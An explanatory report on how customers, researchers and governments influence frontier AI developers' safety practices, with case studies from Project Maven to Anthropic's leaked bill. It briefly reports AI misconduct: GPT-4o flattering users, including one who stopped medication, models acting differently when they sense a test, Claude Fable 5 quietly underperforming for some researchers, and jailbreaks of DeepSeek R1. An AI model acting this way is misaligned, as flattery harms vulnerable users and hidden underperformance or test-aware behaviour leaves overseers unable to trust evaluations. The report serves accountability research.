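# How public pressure, outside research and governments change AI companies' safety practices

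## What outsiders try to change, and how to tell whether they succeeded

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they write most of their own safety rules. These companies, called developers, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; xAI; and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Customers, researchers and governments have all tried to change how developers handle the risks of these models. It is hard to tell whether their efforts caused a particular change, because developers also change course for their own commercial, legal and technical reasons.

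### What developers do about safety

A developer's safety practices are whatever it does to limit harm from its models. Testing before release means checking whether a model can, for example, help with a cyberattack, and having "red teams" attack it as an adversary would. Safeguards are protections for a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous questions or answers, and banning abusive accounts. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past these safeguards. Security means preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Release decisions determine whether, when and to whom a company releases a model. The company can start with a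 few vetted users, sell access online while keeping the weights private, or let anyone download them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of twelve developers. Most cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and models that act or do AI research on their own. The core of a framework is usually an if-then rule. A promise to stop training or release at a stated danger level is called a pause commitment. In the versions the report compared, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at its "critical" risk level until safeguards and security met a matching standard. Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" level and to stop developing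 one at its "critical" level.

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later.

### Who presses, and with what

A lever is a way for people outside a developer's management to change what the developer does. Customers, campaigners and employees use public pressure, which can mean canceling subscriptions, protesting, refusing to work on a project, resigning, or taking documents to a journalist. Employees are included because, although they work for the company, they are outside its management.

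Academics, independent evaluators and government testing institutes try to influence companies through researcher scrutiny. Much of this is outside testing, in which people the company does not employ examine a model or the company's safety claims. Anyone with an account can test a public product, but deeper access requires the company's permission. For example, Anthropic allowed a METR staff member to spend three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents, and the staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

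Two government institutes matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release, and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI is small for this job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had been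 renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

These institutes examine models and give advice, but they depend on developers for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed 17 days later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

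Government direction comes from legislators, regulators, prosecutors and executive officials. A binding rule is a law or regulation with penalties that applies to every developer within its scope. A direct order is an instruction to one named company about one model or contract. Officials can also ask companies to act, which usually leads to a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. The Seoul promises and the safety pact of September 2026 were both voluntary commitments. For the pact, President Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing". ABC News noted that two months later the administration had still not explained how it would monitor what they did.

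### Five things that can change

Outsiders may be after a change in any of these:

- Policy text, meaning what a developer promises in its safety framework and other published rules.
- Disclosure, meaning what it reveals about its models, tests and accidents.
- Model or product behaviour, meaning what the model does when someone uses it and what the product around it allows.
- Release timing, meaning when a model comes out, if it does.
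- Corporate governance, meaning who holds power over these decisions: the board, the owners, a safety committee.

Policy text and disclosure are the easiest changes to study because companies publish them in dated documents. They are weak evidence that behaviour, timing or governance changed as well. A framework consists largely of promises about situations that may never arise, and when one does, outsiders can rarely check what happened. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard outside audit exists. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. New wording takes a few days of staff time, while holding back a finished model can lose customers to a less cautious competitor. An easy response to pressure is therefore symbolic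 compliance, which means adopting the documents and titles of safety without changing what the company does.

Policy text also changes more than it appears to. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from February 2026 onwards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For 64 per cent of the material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The account mentioned the commitment or its general class in 34 per cent of all changes, but contained nothing on the subject in another 30 per cent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By this measure, companies left 70 per cent of the weakenings unannounced,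 compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

A language model did the first round of Zhu's coding and no second person coded independently, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is harder to attribute to coding error, because it appeared in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could compare them. But the study only compares documents, and a developer may continue a practice after deleting the sentence that describes it, or add a sentence about a practice it never starts.

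Disclosure is also weak evidence, because a system card covers tests that the developer chose, ran and interpreted, and publishing a bad result does not fix the model. The tests can mislead the developer too, because models increasingly recognize signs of a test and behave differently during it, Bengio and colleagues report. Leading developers also run more capable systems in-house than any they sell. Disclosure can still matter a good deal later, when a journalist or prosecutor holds a company to what it published, but any resulting change needs separate evidence.

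There is better evidence for some of the other things outsiders try to change. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same questions before and after a campaign and compare the answers. Release dates are public, but companies usually keep their original planned dates secret, and nobody can measure a delay without them. Changes in governance appear in company filings, but a new safety committee, like a new policy, can exist without affecting what the company does.

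### Four tests for crediting a lever

Suppose that a change did happen. The case for crediting a particular lever with it is good to the extent that:

- the change followed the pressure closely;
- the company, or its internal documents, gave the pressure as the reason;
- companies not exposed to the pressure did not change;
- the change outlasted the attention.

In an invented case, two developers, Halden and Corvid, have similar chatbots. On 3 March a consumer group publishes transcripts in which Halden's chatbot recommends doses of diet pills to a user who gave their age as 14. The group did not test Corvid's chatbot. On 24 March Halden announces that its chatbot will now refuse such questions, and that it will delay its next model from 1 April to 15 May for extra tests with young users. Its chief executive writes that the parents who complained were right. Corvid changes nothing that year.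 In November, long after press coverage has ended, a university team repeats the group's questions and finds that Halden's chatbot still refuses them.

On these facts, the consumer group deserves credit for the refusals, which pass all four tests. The delay passes three. The fourth, whether the change lasts, needs rewording because a delay is temporary by nature. The test should be whether Halden also holds back its next model to try it out with young users, without public pressure.

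More facts could overturn this conclusion. If a lawsuit revealed that Halden's engineering schedule from January already included the new filter, with a launch date of 22 March, the transcripts would have come shortly before the change without causing it. Developers alter their products so often that some relevant change will follow almost any protest within a month or two. Judging influence by quick reactions will also favour newspaper scandals over laws, because laws take years to pass and companies may prepare for them long before they take effect.

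The reason a company gives for a change can be an excuse. Perhaps Halden's engineers had found a fault in the new model in February that would have delayed its release until May anyway, and the company said it was listening to parents because that sounded better than admitting the product was unfinished. A company that expects lawsuits may instead deny that it gave way to critics, because a concession can look like an admission of fault. Internal documents are therefore better evidence than press releases, although employees who expect a court to read their messages may write with that in mind.

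Corvid's inaction, which looks like the best evidence in the case, rules out causes that affected both companies equally, such as a new rule for app stores, but not a cause that affected only Halden. For example, a 14-year-old might have ended up in hospital in January after following the advice of Halden's chatbot. The news could have led the consumer group to run its tests and, separately, led Halden's staff to start work on a filter. The hospital case would then have caused both the pressure and the change, and Corvid, with no such case, would have done nothing whether or not the group published its results. The comparison can also hide a campaign's effect. If Corvid's lawyers had read the transcripts and had the filter copied, both companies would have changed, and the campaign would seem to have made no difference even though it had caused both changes.

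The refusals in November may have happened only because nobody had a reason to remove the filter, or because the model that Halden released in May was better at refusing such questions anyway. It's also possible for a change to end even though the outsiders' effort succeeded. Halden might have dropped the filter in June because it had begun to check users' ages.

Each test can go wrong in its own way, so passing several is stronger evidence when their weaknesses differ. In the Halden case, the most useful evidence would be an internal message from the days after 3 March in which a manager orders the filter and mentions the transcripts. It would rule out both the planned change and the public excuse as explanations and count strongly against the hospital story, whereas a second press release would do none of this.

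### What the record leaves out

Evidence such as a January schedule or a manager's message is seldom available in real cases. There are also few companies to study, and those that publish most supply most of the evidence. Of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection, only seven had issued more than one labelled version of a framework. Those seven had issued 26 versions between them, nine of which were Anthropic's. Critics can catch a developer weakening a promise in its framework only if it has published one, and they have more chances when it has published many versions. Zhu's collection does not include DeepSeek. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published no framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of such documents.

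Most of the evidence also comes from what companies and governments choose to publish, and governments have recently chosen to publish less. CAISI stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that same month but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders often have to rely on a developer's own account of whether government testing made it fix something before release.

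There are almost no controlled comparisons, because companies don't face boycotts or subpoenas at random. Campaigners and prosecutors target the largest and best-known developers, which differ from the others in many ways besides the pressure on them. All the developers also follow the same news and hire from the same pool of people. The closest thing to an experiment is an audit of face-analysis systems, an older technology, which made it possible to compare companies that had been named with others that had not.

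## The case for public pressure: customers, campaigners and employees

Supporters of public pressure argue that an AI company depends on its customers, its engineers and the reputation it needs to keep both. Customers can switch to a rival's chatbot in a minute, and every competitor is trying to hire the engineers. Outsiders can threaten all three without a law. If enough of them do so at once, a profitable practice starts to lose money and the company may drop it within days, while a statute takes years to pass and lobbyists can block it.

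Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and the story makes Anthropic look good, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

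### How a campaign works

The economist David Baron gave this kind of conflict a name. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, used the title phrase for attempts to settle a dispute without lawmaking or the courts, for instance through a boycott. Two years later Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled a single campaign as an offer. The activists promise a company some reward, such as public praise, if it meets their demand, and threaten it with harm if it refuses. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit if it carries on as before, π(x_D) for its profit if it meets the demand, r for the value of the reward and h for the cost of the harm. The company gives in if

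π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

A developer gives in to campaigners if complying costs no more than the reward they offer plus the harm they threaten. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $30 million in lost sales, praise from campaigners is worth $2 million, and their boycott would cost $20 million. The developer refuses, because the praise and the avoided boycott are worth only $22 million together. It would have accepted a demand costing $22 million, and campaigners who knew these figures would ask for exactly that much.

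Some companies refuse on principle whatever the figures. Let p be the chance that a target is not one of them. In the example that Baron and Diermeier work through, the harm that activists threaten is

h = pγ / 2ηβ(1 − p)

where γ is how much the activists value each unit of change, η is what each unit costs the company, and β measures how expensive it is for the activists to do harm. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the threat, so companies that look likely to yield attract the fiercest campaigns. The cost of yielding has an even stronger effect on what activists can ask for: if η doubles, the demand shrinks to a quarter of its size.

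This helps explain why campaigners often attack companies that partly agree with them. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, chose Ford over General Motors as the target of its climate campaign, although GM had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand that a campaign could damage, its chairman was known as an environmentalist, and it had broken a promise on fuel economy. Other groups were already campaigning against it.

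The same group's logging campaign shows why the company with the most exposed reputation tends to give in first. Few people buy directly from a timber company like Boise Cascade, so the campaigners put pressure on its customers. The copy-shop chain Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying products made from old-growth timber. Home Depot followed, and then Lowe's, which gave in before the group had run any advertisements against it. Facing the loss of part of its market, Boise Cascade then agreed to stop logging old-growth forests. A company that has conceded also has a reason to want its rivals to do the same, since it now bears a cost they don't. After Citigroup gave in to a campaign over the projects it financed, its chief executive offered to call the next two banks on the campaign's list and urge them to follow.

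A threat works only if the company believes it. The Rainforest Action Network expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and it kept up a campaign against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years with little prospect of success. Activists can build a reputation for carrying out threats more easily than companies can, because activists run many campaigns while most companies face few. A company can head off a campaign by changing early. In the worked example, this takes less than half the change that activists would otherwise demand, provided the company trusts them to leave it alone afterwards.

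Theories of how activists influence firms came before much of the evidence. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, described their analysis of American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003 as one of the first empirical studies of the subject. A later study of climate activists and American oil and gas firms weakens the case for public pressure. Hiatt (2019), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, found that firms adopted new practices internally when activists worked through government, but changed how they presented themselves to outsiders when activists pressed them directly. This fits the model, because giving ground on climate change is very expensive for an oil company. Direct pressure may work better on AI companies if campaigners' demands cost them less.

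### Cage-free eggs as a precedent

AI campaigners often cite the campaigns for farm animals, where companies changed what they bought. Between 2015 and 2018, animal groups got almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate policies on animal welfare in ten years. He wrote in 2023 that almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, 88 per cent of those that had promised to do so by the end of 2022.

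That is a high rate for voluntary promises, but it is a share of companies, not hens, and it excludes promises that were not yet due. Many American supermarkets had set a deadline of 2025. Kroger, one of the largest, replaced its target of 100 per cent cage-free eggs by that year with about 70 per cent by 2030. Fewer than half of American laying hens were cage-free at the start of 2025. California and several other states had also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some of the change would have happened without the pledges.

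The campaigners also divided the work. Some groups advised companies in private, while others organized protests against companies that would not talk. Baron (2012) added this distinction between cooperative and confrontational activists to the theory. The online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* supports the tactic. Participants playing companies were more willing to work with the cooperative activist when the confrontational one could do more harm. AI has plenty of expert advisers and a few protest groups, but not many organizations with paid staff who keep up pressure on one company for years.

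The comparison with cage-free campaigns is weakest on cost. A restaurant chain that goes cage-free pays somewhat more for eggs and can calculate the increase in advance, while a developer that delays a model may permanently lose customers to a competitor, and nobody can put an upper limit on that loss. However, a close race also makes a developer more vulnerable to pressure, because losing a dozen researchers or a month of good publicity matters more when rivals are weeks behind. Which effect is larger is unclear and probably depends on what campaigners ask for.

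Egg campaigners also had a demand that anyone could check, because a hen is either in a cage or not. "Make your models safe" is closer to "treat animals well", which food companies were always happy to promise. When campaigners did not know the right standard, as when they wanted farms to switch to slower-growing breeds of chicken, they asked companies to follow whatever a named certifier decided. AI has no certifier with that standing. If the analogy holds, public pressure on developers should work best when the demand is specific, easy to verify and cheap to meet.

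### Google employees and Project Maven

The first big test of public pressure on an AI company came from Google's own staff. In 2017 Google took on work for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Word spread among employees, and the press reported the work in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned.

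On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

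The timing and the stated reason both support the view that employ ​ee pressure changed Google's decision. But Microsoft's employees also protested against military contracts in 2018 and 2019, and Microsoft kept the contracts. Google had less military business to lose. Reports put the Maven contract at between $9 million and $15 million, in a year when Google's parent company took in over $130 billion, although managers hoped for much more military revenue later.

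The protest kept Google out of some military work for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google's restrictions did not last. In December 2022 Google was one of four companies to win another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. By the end of that year the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini models to its staff. Employees had also lost influence. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 of them after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

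Employees have since taken their most ambitious demand to the US government. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They appealed to the government because each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed it, so the demand had some support among senior company figures. Like the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, the statement asked for something that no developer could easily grant on its own.

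### OpenAI's exit agreements

A much smaller demand succeeded in less than a week. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees either to promise never to criticize the company or to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

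The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never taken anyone's equity back. On 22 May Vox published company documents that contained such a clause and had his signature on them. By 23 May OpenAI was writing to former employees to release them from the promise and say it would not cancel their equity.

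It is hard to think of another explanation for this. OpenAI had used the agreements for years and dropped them within six days of the story. Dropping them didn't reduce sales or delay any model. Refusing would have been dangerous, because current employees also held equity and had just learned that the company might threaten to take it away. The release from the agreements was still in effect in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked a court for permission to argue against OpenAI's plan to restructure, which they could hardly have done under the old terms.

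The pressure on OpenAI also had the domino effect that Baron and Diermeier describe. In July 2024, after questions on an online forum, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said it would stop. These changes let former employees tell outsiders what went on inside the two companies, though they did not immediately make either company safer.

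### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. Within days users were posting examples of absurd flattery. The model praised ridiculous business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April and restored an earlier version.

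Complaints clearly contributed to the withdrawal, although OpenAI said that it was also watching how the model behaved and might have acted anyway. In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more inclined to please. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI gave their view more weight. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery.

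The public helped cause the problem and also got it fixed. People liked praise when they were rating single answers, but objected when they saw screenshots of how extreme the praise had become. OpenAI could easily go back because the older version was ready to use. It also promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases, which changed its testing as well as one product. The faulty update never returned, but the version that replaced it was still known for being agreeable, and this caused a different dispute in August.

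### The cancellations of early 2026

On 27 February 2026, hours after the US government cut off Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the military use of its models, OpenAI announced a contract to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Many users believed OpenAI had won the contract by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the next day. Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

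On 2 March Altman said that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He published additional terms under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract modification before they could use the systems.

The boycott did not achieve its organizers' goal of getting OpenAI to give up the contract. Nor was it the only pressure behind the new terms. Lawyers had spent the weekend pointing out flaws in the published wording, and some of OpenAI's own employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits. The campaign said that 1.5 million people had taken part, but that included people who had only shared its message. OpenAI was reporting 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers at the time. Even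 if every participant had been a subscriber who quit, OpenAI would have lost 3 per cent of its subscribers, enough to notice but not to threaten the business. A one-day jump in uninstalls also doesn't show how many people came back. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new terms changed anything the Pentagon does.

The episode departed from the theory in one respect. Baron and Diermeier argue that campaigns rely on threats because activists have little ability to reward a company, but here customers who left one developer went straight to another that had just suffered heavily for its restrictions. Such rewards could matter more in AI than in timber because customers can switch AI products so easily.

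### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also preempt (override) some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

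Safety advocates had expected better from Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the company's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, who would not be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

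Within four days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised that the company would change the draft bill's wording on preemption to make clear that states kept an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He offered only further discussion of the rules and thresholds for blocking a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced the reply and objected that it did not address the worst problem, which was that the government needs to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

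The concession on preemption has held so far. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). In December, he said that he had not read the draft, that his staff had gone beyond their task and that the preemption language was too broad (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). But he also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. If so, the critics held the company to a view it already said it held. They won new wording in a proposal. This required almost nothing of Anthropic, and no model or test changed as a result.

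They were also a few dozen specialists with no boycott behind them. Their influence came from Anthropic's reputation as the careful developer, which helps it a lot in hiring and in Washington. A company without that reputation could have ignored them, much as General Motors had less to fear than Ford.

### When users demanded the riskier model

The public's fastest victory worked against safety. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. This was an improvement from a safety point of view. In OpenAI's own tests, which used questions designed to draw out flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so less than 6 per cent of the time.

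Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a source of emotional support. They flooded an online question session with Altman on 8 August and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. He said that day that paying users could keep GPT-4o. Within a week, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer.

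This campaign does better on the four tests than most campaigns for safety. OpenAI reversed itself in about a day, openly said it was responding to users, and kept GPT-4o available for another six months. Throughout that time, critics warned that the model's tendency to agree too readily was dangerous for people who were lonely, delusional or suicidal, and bereaved families were suing OpenAI over conversations with it. The users who wanted it back were the ones who cared most about the product and paid for it. People the model had harmed were less likely to organize, and some of them may have asked for its return.

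OpenAI resisted some of this pressure. In September 2025 it began passing sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, even when the user had picked GPT-4o, and kept doing so despite angry complaints. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Those users protested again, and this time OpenAI ignored them. By then they mattered little commercially and the lawsuits had made the model a liability, so the retirement doesn't show that the public had come to favour safety.

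This dispute was over one product, and the same kind of pressure had got the flattering update removed in April. But customers push for whatever they want, and nothing in the model of a campaign favours good demands over bad ones. Customers notice coldness, refusals and delays at once, but they can't see whether a developer has protected its model's weights or properly tested whether the model would help with biological weapons.

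### Polls, purchases and votes

Opinion polls suggest broad public support for AI safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing the technology more slowly. However, respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and the result doesn't show which rules they want. It is also unclear whether worry about the most extreme risks is growing. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

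In a randomized trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British research group, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Damage to the environment was the most motivating harm. On a scale where it scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the study. That is stronger evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes only a few seconds.

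People seem to behave similarly outside the laboratory. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, attracted about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre and ended the project. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed data centres near where they live. People turn out over water, noise and electricity bills, and a developer can meet those objections by building elsewhere without changing its models.

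Most of the evidence on customer pressure comes from the two ChatGPT revolts, one against a military contract and the other in favour of a riskier model. Neither shows customers leaving a developer because it tested too little or released too soon, the practices safety campaigners care about most. Businesses could demand more than individuals because they sign large contracts and can write conditions into them, but they have published little about the safety terms they ask for.

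Votes are even harder to interpret. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity, after a campaign about power bills in which data centres featured heavily. This is a sign that AI's side effects can influence an election, but it is little evidence of how the safety of models affects votes. Public concern also has to overcome organized interests. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with federal policy on nearly 1,800 questions and found in 2014 that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect once they accounted for those of the wealthy and of interest groups. Campaigners respond that money has the most influence on obscure questions and loses some of that influence once voters pay attention. Voters in several countries now pay attention to child safety, but few voters could describe the testing of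 frontier models.

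## The case for researcher scrutiny: audits, tests and public grades

Only a few hundred specialists can judge how a developer tests a frontier model, but they can often show exactly what the tests missed. Supporters of researcher scrutiny argue that this precision makes up for the specialists' small numbers. A demonstrated fault is usually easy to fix, because the researcher has already found it, and embarrassing to leave, because anyone can repeat the demonstration. In Baron and Diermeier's model, even a mild threat should be enough to make a company meet a demand that costs it so little.

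Researchers can also alert a company to safety problems it doesn't know about, which a boycott can't do. Even a developer that wants its product to be safe will sell an unsafe one if its staff miss the problem. Researchers who publish a fault both inform the company and threaten its reputation. Those who test a model by agreement with the company mostly just inform it. Organizations that grade developers against each other tell them little that is new and rely on them not wanting to come last.

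### The companies that an audit named

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

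Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program got wrong.

| Company | Named in first audit? | All faces, first audit | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
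| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | no test | 8.7 | no test | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | no test | 6.6 | no test | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and each improved most on the group on which it had done worst. Amazon's program still misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women, about as many as IBM's had before the audit. Microsoft came close to giving the audit as its reason when it announced its new version in June 2018, referring to recent concerns that such software worked less well on darker skin.

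The comparison lacks earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, and both may have improved by August 2018 from an even worse start. The companies in the first audit were also not chosen at random, and Microsoft may have been readier than Amazon to fix this kind of problem. A company could also have tuned its program to photographs it expected to be tested on again.

Even so, naming companies probably helped lower their error rates. Newspapers around the world covered the first audit, so Amazon and Kairos could easily have learned that software like theirs tended to fail on darker-skinned women. Six months later, their error rates for those women were still higher than those of any company the audit had named.

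Naming Amazon did not have the same effect at first. After the second audit came out in January 2019, Amazon disputed the method, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product and had confused guessing a person's gender with recognizing a face. It is also hard to tell whether the repairs lasted, because IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender.

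This evidence comes from past cases, and the fault was unusually easy to measure. Each guess was right or wrong, and a company could bring the error rate down by training on more varied faces. Nobody has a similar set of correct answers for testing whether a frontier model would deceive the people running it. Even for simpler systems, *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) reported that it was still difficult to turn audits into corporate accountability.

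### Cheap repairs and expensive ones

DeepSeek's record shows how much a company's response to outside research depends on how easy the problem is to fix. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed it within about an hour of hearing from Wiz. In the same week, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and it refused none of them.

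The second fault was much harder to fix. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's updated R1, released that May, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, but its result agrees with Cisco's. A database can be closed in minutes without upsetting anyone, but making a model refuse reliably takes more training and annoys some users, and few of DeepSeek's customers were asking for it.

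In June 2026, Anthropic gave way to researchers over a different sort of complaint. It had a policy of quietly making its new model, Claude Fable 5, less useful to researchers who were using it to build competing AI models, and researchers said this sabotaged their work. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported that by 11 June Anthropic had told Wired it was walking the policy back.

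The speed of the reversal and the public criticism both suggest that the researchers caused it. Anthropic gave up some protection against rivals, but it kept the goodwill of academics whose work it relies on and whose students it hires. Dropping the policy mattered for outside testing, because researchers can't trust any measurement of what a model can do if they can't tell whether it is weak or secretly holding back. But the policy was not a usual safety fault, and dropping it did not make the model less dangerous.

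### Testing with the company's consent

Testers invited by a developer can see much that the public can't. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

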